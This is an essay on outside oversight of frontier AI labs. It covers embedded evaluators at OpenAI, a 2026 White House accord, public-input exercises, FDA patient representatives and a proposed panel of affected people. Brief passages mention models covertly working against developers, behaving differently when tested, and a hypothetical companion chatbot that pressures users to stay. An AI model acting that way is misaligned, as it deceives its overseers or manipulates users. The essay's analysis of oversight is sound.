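OpenAI used to control its evaluators more tightly. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts that required outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI offered all of these testers payment or free use of its models, though some declined. It never made payment depend on the results.

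The same document contains the clearest example of outside experts changing something before a launch. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI tried to make them as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user might achieve. Outside reviewers recommended changes to this test. OpenAI adopted some, recorded which ones, and explained why it rejected the others. Most affected people never get such a reasoned reply, though this one concerned how to run the test, not whether to release the models.

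In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them, and each has a defined subject:

- Apollo Research examines whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers.
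- Transluce reviews how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training.

Apollo Research has six people there for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), while Transluce has only six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Apollo will publish two reports. Its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it another way, perhaps from computer logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it,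 Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than he pledged. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of organisations. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but it is hard to call it a public check because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

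The case for working inside a lab is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Similarly, Amsterdam's benefit recipients first heard of the welfare algorithm about two years after the city started designing it.

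### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the other deadlines. By 31 December each company must also form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it must have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance.

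The accord is nonbinding, as Semafor reported in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a lab could hire one on 31 December, release a model in January and receive the audit in June without breaking its promise. None of the listed deadlines covers publishing the audit results, which even New York's weak hiring law requires.

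Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly also plan to set up a joint body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the labs modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification could help if it stopped labs from choosing the least demanding auditor.

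The comparison with FINRA makes the labs' authority look stronger than it is, though. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and a federal agency supervises it. The labs had also wanted federal oversight for their authority, according to The Information, but the plan stalled inside the administration. They are now going ahead without it and have not set out any enforcement powers. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have instead proposed that each AI company have its own independent body.

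The federal government may have more power over releases than all these bodies. According to SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, Anthropic spent 19 days in mid-2026 negotiating an end to a government suspension of its Fable model. A government agency approved the settings of the model's cybersecurity filters before the suspension ended. SpeechMap objects that this amounts to regulation without a new law. To people worried about cyberattacks, it also showed that the government's power to delay a model works. But American officials answer to American voters, and many of the people these models affect live elsewhere.

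### Who answers to affected people

Affected people do not choose anyone in these arrangements. Benefit claimants, teenagers who use chatbots and workers whose employers buy AI models cannot vote for or remove Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's committee or METR's staff.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which requires their directors to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. But those people have no right to enforce this duty. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to do so. If a chatbot harmed a child, the child's parents could sue over the harm, but they could not ask a court to rule that the directors had given children's interests too little weight.

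### The case for leaving it to experts

Safety experts can protect people who did not choose them, as a bridge inspector protects every driver. Almost everyone wants to avoid a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help, so an evaluator who prevents one serves both claimants and shareholders, and electing the evaluator would add little.

Most affected people also can't assess such risks. Judging whether a model hides its intentions takes technical skill and access to records that a lab cannot safely publish. Writing about more familiar dangers in *Risk and Reason* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the public often fears vivid hazards out of proportion to their likelihood, and that governments should rely more on experts and cost-benefit analysis. A panel of laypeople might spend its time on an alarming but harmless conversation with a model and miss a real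 weakness in the biology safeguards.

This argument works best when everybody faces roughly the same danger and the main question is how large it is, but experts sometimes disagree even about that. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while generalist forecasters with strong records gave a median of 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. A lab that wanted permission to release a model could find qualified people on either side.

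### What experts leave open

Even if evaluators agreed on the size of a risk, that would not settle whether to accept it. Suppose they all agree that a new model adds a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills thousands, and that it will also speed up medical research. An expert in biosecurity has no special authority to decide whether the faster research justifies the risk, particularly when the company earns the revenue and people who never use the model share the danger.

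The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies of such differences in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one, members of an American civic group, the League of Women Voters, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' judgements closely followed expected deaths per year. Laypeople gave more weight to whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe, whether people could control it and whether it threatened future generations. Some may also have had the death rates wrong, but a person who knows the correct figures can still reasonably object more to a danger that others have imposed than to one they chose.

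Experts can also miss facts that affected people know. Brian Wynne, a sociologist, studied sheep farmers in Cumbria in northern England after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive caesium over their land. Government scientists expected contamination in the sheep to fall within weeks. They had relied on research into clay soils, but on Cumbria's acidic peat the caesium stayed in the vegetation for years. The farmers could not have measured the caesium themselves, but Wynne's *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) reports that they warned one experiment would fail because it kept sheep in pens when they normally grazed the open hills. The scientists later abandoned the experiment.

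Frontier evaluators could have similar gaps. OpenAI's first embedded assessments concentrate on how models behave during training and internal use, according to the company's announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz. If ChatGPT remembered everything its users said, the assessors might establish that the model wasn't deceiving its developers, but a women's refuge would probably ask whether a violent partner who picked up the user's phone could find out that the user was planning to leave. OpenAI's Expert Council could raise some questions like this about well-being.

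The case for relying on experts is strong for a bioweapons safeguard and much weaker for a memory feature or an erotic chatbot, where people's interests differ and they hold some of the relevant knowledge themselves. A single release can raise both kinds of question, and the 2026 arrangements were designed mostly for the kind a bioweapons safeguard raises.

### Asking the public

OpenAI lists "collective alignment" among its sources of outside advice, alongside safety testing and the Expert Council. In August 2025 it reported on a project in which more than 1,000 people from around the world judged answers to contested questions. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and changed some of the document's wording. The company chose the questions and decided which changes to accept.

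In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a small model on the resulting rules. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and did about as well on tests of language and maths. The public's rules also put more emphasis on accessibility for disabled people than Anthropic's did.

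Anthropic used one of those ideas in Claude 3, released in March 2024. In the model card, it wrote that it had added a principle on respecting disability rights and credited the public exercise. This is good evidence of influence, because the company named the source of a specific change. Neither company has reported that a public-input exercise delayed or cancelled a release. Both asked people how a model should behave, not whether a particular model should be released.

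## A worked design for a representative at a frontier lab

American drug regulators have seated patients beside scientific experts since 1993, and the closest existing proposal for AI would copy that arrangement. *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (Lenhart, 2026), a memo from June, suggests a formal role for "decision subjects", the people to whom an AI-assisted decision applies, such as those seeking a job, a housing voucher or bail. The memo deals with government purchasing and standards, so a frontier lab would need a different design. The lab could still learn from the patient representatives and from the lay members of research ethics committees.

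### Lenhart's proposal

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, would consult these representatives when it buys AI for important decisions about people. They could help identify risks, plan tests before the agency awards a contract and monitor the system afterwards. NIST would consult them when it drafts standards for a particular use, such as hiring. Congress would write similar programmes into future AI laws. Companies often sell the same software to public and private customers, so Lenhart hopes improvements made for the government would reach private customers too.

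The representatives would advise on questions that statistics alone can't settle, such as what error rate is acceptable, what counts as an incident and what a deployer should disclose. To assess hiring software, an agency might recruit jobseekers through job centres and public libraries. The agency would train them and later check whether they had changed any decisions.

The draft legal text is weaker than these ambitions. An agency would have to find ways to "solicit the views" of decision subjects and encourage them to take part in appropriate meetings, but it would not have to respond to them or wait for their views before acting. This amounts to consultation, which Amsterdam's benefit recipients already had.

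### How the FDA recruits and prepares patients

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, began involving patients after people with AIDS disputed how researchers designed drug trials. It opened an AIDS office in 1988. The first patient representative joined one of its advisory committees in 1993, and patients got votes in 1996, according to an FDA timeline. The FDA now has more than 200 patient representatives.

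The FDA requires candidates to have had the disease or been the main carer for someone who has. It also expects them to know the treatments and to be objective while speaking for others. It checks their finances for conflicts of interest and appoints them as temporary government employees, which lets them see confidential information. Their training covers how the agency makes decisions and what might happen in a meeting.

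The FDA sends patients the papers two to three weeks before a meeting, and staff answer questions about them. It pays patients for their time and travel. Patients can vote on committees that review drugs and biological products, but not on panels for medical devices. Terms last four years, but the agency calls on patients only when it needs them, so some never serve.

### How much the patients influence

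The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' recommendations. Joseph Daval's study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that it did so in 262 of 298 cases (88%) between 2010 and 2021 (cited in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings*, 2025). But the study did not measure how patients and other non-experts affected the votes. A later study of people who speak from the floor at these meetings, described in Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences, conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings*, did not measure their influence either.

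A single patient on an FDA advisory committee rarely decides a vote. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings, with a median of 15 members taking part. On a committee that size, the patient's vote changes the majority only if the other 14 members split 7–7. Three of the 88 votes ended in a tie.

Patients may matter more in the discussion. Lenhart quotes FDA staff who say patients ask questions that "would never be raised" otherwise, although patients have complained that they don't know whether they changed anything. Patients may also get less time to speak. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* analysed 49 meetings and found that voting members who were neither doctors nor statisticians spoke 213 fewer words than doctors, when the average was about 1,230. The comparison excludes patients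 because they have no vote on those panels, but they also lack medical training.

Drug companies could influence patient representatives by funding the advocacy groups they belong to. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 26% of them, the patient representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. The figure is 38% when consumer representatives, who speak for the general public, are also counted. At 11% of meetings, a patient or consumer representative had ties to a group funded by the maker of the drug under review.

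Many of these ties never came up at the meeting. The FDA's disclosure form covers them in a catch-all section that makes up about 2% of the form. Nobody has shown that the ties changed any votes, and people who run patient groups may be better prepared than others. But a lab that screened only its representatives' personal finances would miss ties like these.

The committees have also become less secure. The FDA consulted them less often between 2010 and 2021. George Tidmarsh, until recently the head of the agency's drug centre, wanted to stop asking panels to vote on individual drugs, according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. A patient on a committee can't vote unless the agency calls a meeting, so a lab's representatives would need a right to review releases without an invitation.

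### Lay members of ethics committees

Research ethics committees can reject a study on human volunteers, so their lay members share a power that no outside adviser to a frontier lab has. American rules require at least one member who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution, but one person can meet both requirements. A committee in Britain's health service has up to 18 members, a third of them lay, according to *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*.

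Lay members mostly concentrate on the consent form, which explains the study to volunteers. For *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members*, Sengupta and Lo (2003) interviewed 32 of them from 11 American committees by phone. For 94%, the main contribution was simplifying consent forms. Most had good experiences with the scientists, but 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by them, and 47% mentioned a lack of training. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* surveyed about 25 non-scientists at the US National Institutes of Health, and nearly three-quarters considered the consent form their main duty.

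Those surveys are small and self-reported, but recordings of meetings show broadly the same pattern. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) taped 17 meetings for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*. Community members were rarely the lead reviewer of a study, and were less active than others as second or third reviewers. When they had no assigned review, they played a much bigger part and talked more about consent. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) found that at eight American medical centres, chairs and lead reviewers contributed substantially while other members said little, so laypeople are not the only quiet members.

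Institutional review boards are often unsure whom their community members represent. Klitzman interviewed 46 people from 34 institutions, mostly board chairs and administrators, for *Institutional Review Board Community Members*. Many boards found community members by word of mouth, and some chose retired professionals. One community member worked for a company whose studies the board reviewed. Community members could still have influence. One board gave their opinions extra weight and postponed studies when the consent form wasn't clear.

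*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) found 38 studies, but few on whether membership affects decisions and none on including the views of people who had taken part in research. In one of the studies, non-scientists on ethics committees thought they lacked expertise, while members of community advisory boards considered themselves experts on their own communities. A lab would therefore do better to recruit people for a particular experience than for being ordinary members of the public.

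### A companion for 200 million users

Suppose a lab wants to add a companion to a chatbot with 200 million users. The companion has a name and a voice, remembers what people tell it and messages them if they have been away for a day. The lab plans to launch it on 1 June. The dates and figures in this example are illustrative.

Three bodies share the work, and a trust like the one that funds Meta's Oversight Board pays for them.

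| Body | When it acts | Task | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of nine | Before launch | Speak for affected people | Delay the launch by 14 days |
| Auditor | Before and after launch | Test the lab's claims | Publish the results |
| Ombuds office | After launch | Investigate complaints and find patterns | Make recommendations that the lab must answer |

Combining the three would cause problems. An ombudsperson has to hear complaints impartially, which is difficult after arguing against the launch. Panel members may know what it is like to depend on a chatbot, but most couldn't test one. The auditor can measure how often the companion behaves badly, but the panel should judge what rate is acceptable.

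### Who gets the nine seats

Adult users get three seats, minors two, bereaved families two and people who don't use the chatbot two. The lab chooses none of them.

For the users' seats, the auditor writes to a random sample of adult users and draws three names from those who volunteer. This stops the lab from choosing users who favor it, though volunteers will differ from people who ignore the message.

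Children's charities nominate a parent and a youth worker to speak for minors, because a 14-year-old can't easily sign a confidentiality agreement or spend days reading test results. The two adults regularly consult a paid group of teenagers about chatbots in general, without revealing the product.

Support groups nominate two people who each lost a relative who had become intensely attached to a chatbot. A family that is suing the lab may know the most about what went wrong, but it shouldn't see the lab's confidential files during the case. The groups can instead nominate someone whose case has ended or involved another company, though this still excludes some of the lab's best-informed critics from the panel.

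Two of the members are people who don't use the chatbot, because users tell a companion about other people too. A man might tell it every night about his wife's illness and their arguments, and she has no account through which to object. A family counselling service nominates one of these two members, and a domestic violence charity nominates the other.

Organisations can easily end up in seats meant for the people they serve. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes how Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced software that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county reported six meetings to gather the community's views, but its documents treated service providers as the community, and the families appeared only as data subjects. A lab could do the same by filling its panel with psychologists and app developers.

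The nominating organisations must publish their funding, and none may take money from the lab. The nine members serve three-year terms, with three terms ending each year. If the lab gained control of every replacement, it would still need two yearly rounds to choose a majority. With one-year terms, it could replace all nine members in a single round.

Staggered terms delay a takeover by a year. Dividing the nominations among several organisations offers better protection. If the lab could influence only one of the three replacements each year, it would never have more than three of the nine seats.

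### From the first briefing to the launch

The panel hears about the companion four months before the launch, while the lab can still change it cheaply.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The lab describes the idea, and the panel tells the auditor what to test |
| 20 April | The lab and the auditor send their papers |
| 11 May | The panel votes on its recommendations |
| 18 May | The lab replies in writing |
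| 21 May | The panel decides whether to delay the launch |
| 1 June | Planned launch |
| 15 June | Earliest launch if the panel votes for a delay |

The papers the lab gives members include its safety tests, the error rate of its age checks, any objections from staff and the targets for the team building the companion. The targets matter because a team rewarded for longer conversations has a reason to weaken any safeguard that shortens them. Members also try the companion for a week, but they don't get the model itself, its training methods or its security details. After the launch they can discuss how the companion behaves and what the lab told them about its risks, but they must keep users' data and security details confidential.

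At the February briefing, a bereaved mother asks what the companion does when someone says goodbye. The lab believes the companion pressures people to stay in fewer than 1% of conversations. The auditor runs 2,000 test conversations and finds 120 cases, or 6%. If users have ten million conversations a day and these resemble the tests, there would be 600,000 cases a day, compared with fewer than 100,000 under the lab's estimate.

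The panel recommends that the lab correct the chatbot's goodbyes, drop its unprompted messages and let people who don't use it request deletion of the information it has stored about them. The lab agrees to the first and promises a form for the third. It refuses the second because people in its trial returned more often when the chatbot wrote to them, which is the panel's reason for wanting the messages dropped.

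Any five of the nine members can delay each release once, by 14 days, and six vote to delay this one. The lab's directors now have to consider a disagreement that the product team might otherwise have settled alone, and the auditor has time to retest the goodbyes. The lab could offer a compromise, such as sending messages only to adults who switch them on.

If the lab won't compromise, it can launch on 15 June with the messages unchanged. No conciliation committee can overrule the lab, as one could in a German workplace. The panel can publish a dissent that day, including the auditor's results and the lab's written reply. Axon's advisers had to resign to draw that kind of attention to their objections, but panel members can stay and publish another dissent about the next product.

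The dated papers would also record what the lab changed between 20 April and the launch, and why.

The lab grants these powers in a contract with the trust, so the trust can go to court if the lab launches early. The contract exempts urgent security fixes, and the auditor checks afterwards that each one was urgent. A law would be stronger, because the lab could refuse to renew the contract.

### Two thousand complaints a month

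If one in every 100,000 users complains each month, the ombuds office gets 2,000 cases. At eight hours each, the cases take 16,000 hours. An investigator works about 150 hours a month, so the office needs about 107 investigators.

A smaller office could spend ten minutes reading each complaint, then fully investigate 100 chosen at random and the 50 that look most serious. The reading would take about 333 hours and the investigations 1,200, so 11 people could do the work.

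The random cases show which problems are common, and the serious cases help the office find rare ones. If 5% of complaints describe the companion discouraging someone from seeing friends, a random sample of 100 will include at least one such complaint more than 99% of the time. If only 1% do, the sample has a 37% chance of including none, so the office should also search the text of all 2,000 complaints for similar wording.

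These figures depend heavily on the complaint rate. At ten times the rate, just reading the complaints would take about 22 people, and the office would need software to sort them.

Complaints alone would also miss people who have become attached to the companion and don't want to lose it. The auditor could look for them by surveying a random sample of users every few months. Unlike Meta's board, the office should accept complaints from people without an account, such as the wife whose illness the companion remembers.

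When the office finds a pattern, it tells the panel and asks the auditor to test for the pattern. The lab has a duty to assist, like the one Australia introduced after Robodebt, and must keep its test results. Investigators read a user's conversations only with the user's consent.

### Objections from the labs

A lab could object that a general-purpose model has no clear constituency. The FDA can recruit someone with hepatitis to discuss a hepatitis drug, but a new model might help a programmer, mark a student's essay and assess an insurance claim on the same day. Lenhart partly agrees, and in the memo recommends involving decision subjects in particular applications, such as hiring, but considers general standards for testing AI less suitable.

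Choosing representatives for a feature instead of the whole model solves this for the companion, but not for a model released with no particular use in mind, where nine people could speak for only a few of those affected. Even for the companion, nine people can't know how it will affect families in every country. The panel could commission surveys, but it would still have to choose whose problems to study first.

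Leaks are a reasonable worry, because a rival would like to see the lab's plans. The FDA trusts patients with confidential papers from drug companies, although those patients are bound by government ethics rules and the panel would have only a contract. The lab could reduce the risk by leaving the launch date and commercial details out of the February briefing. Employees and contractors will already know about the companion, so telling nine more people adds little risk. The trust, rather than the lab, should investigate any leak and decide whether to remove the person responsible, since the lab might use a leak as an excuse to get rid of a critic.

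A two-week delay can also hurt a lab's position against competitors. If the companion would earn $10 million a month, the delay would postpone about $4.7 million of income and might lose some customers to a rival. But labs accept longer delays for their own reasons, as OpenAI did with adult mode, and this lab could have avoided the delay by dealing with the unprompted messages earlier. A lab whose rivals have no panel would still be at a disadvantage, but a law covering all of them would fix that.

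Campaigners might make the opposite complaint, that the seats are only tokens. The World Health Organization, in guidance cited in *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*, warns against symbolic lay membership and calls for enough lay members to influence decisions. Affected people and those who speak for them fill all nine seats on this panel, so scientists cannot outvote them.

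Even a whole panel can be a token if the lab ignores it, so the panel needs the delay and the right to publish. The lab might also advertise that it "consulted affected people" on a product they opposed. The contract should forbid the lab from mentioning the panel in its marketing without publishing the panel's vote.

The last objection is that laypeople lack the expertise to judge AI. Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, recruited 14 patients to a long-term panel that helps assess the ethics of its AI tools. Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) describe the panel in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* and conclude that involving patients is feasible and valuable despite the technical difficulty. They ran the project or took part in it, so their account is better evidence that patients can do the work than that the patients changed any decisions.

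Training that includes a practice review of an old product would help members. The ethics committees suggest that lay members shouldn't have to lead technical reviews. On this panel, the auditor explains the tests and members ask what the results would mean for someone like them. They might still defer to the auditor too much, as lay members often do to scientists. The panel should leave questions about hidden intentions to evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

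### Which releases the design suits

The panel would work best for features that affect recognisable groups and whose launch can wait two weeks. Examples include companions, long-term memory, advertising inside conversations and a lower minimum age. The panel could also help when a lab withdraws a feature. If the lab shut down the companion after two years, some users would grieve for it, and the panel could ask for several months' notice and a way to save old conversations.

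This design would work less well when another organisation builds its own product on the lab's model. An insurer might use the model to assess claims, and the lab might never learn who the claimants were. The insurer is the deployer, so the claimants need a representative at the insurer. Lenhart's proposal would be more useful if the buyer were a government agency, because the representatives would take part in the purchase.

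If the lab planned to publish a model for anyone to download, the panel could still delay the release. But after the release, the ombuds office would have no records of how people used the model.

The design is weakest for a model that the lab uses only internally, for example to write code or run experiments. There is no launch to delay, and nobody outside the company would know enough to complain. A serious accident or a stolen model could still harm people who have never used the lab's products. The lab could agree to tell the panel whenever it starts using a more capable model internally, but nine people chosen for what they know about companions would have little basis for judging the danger.
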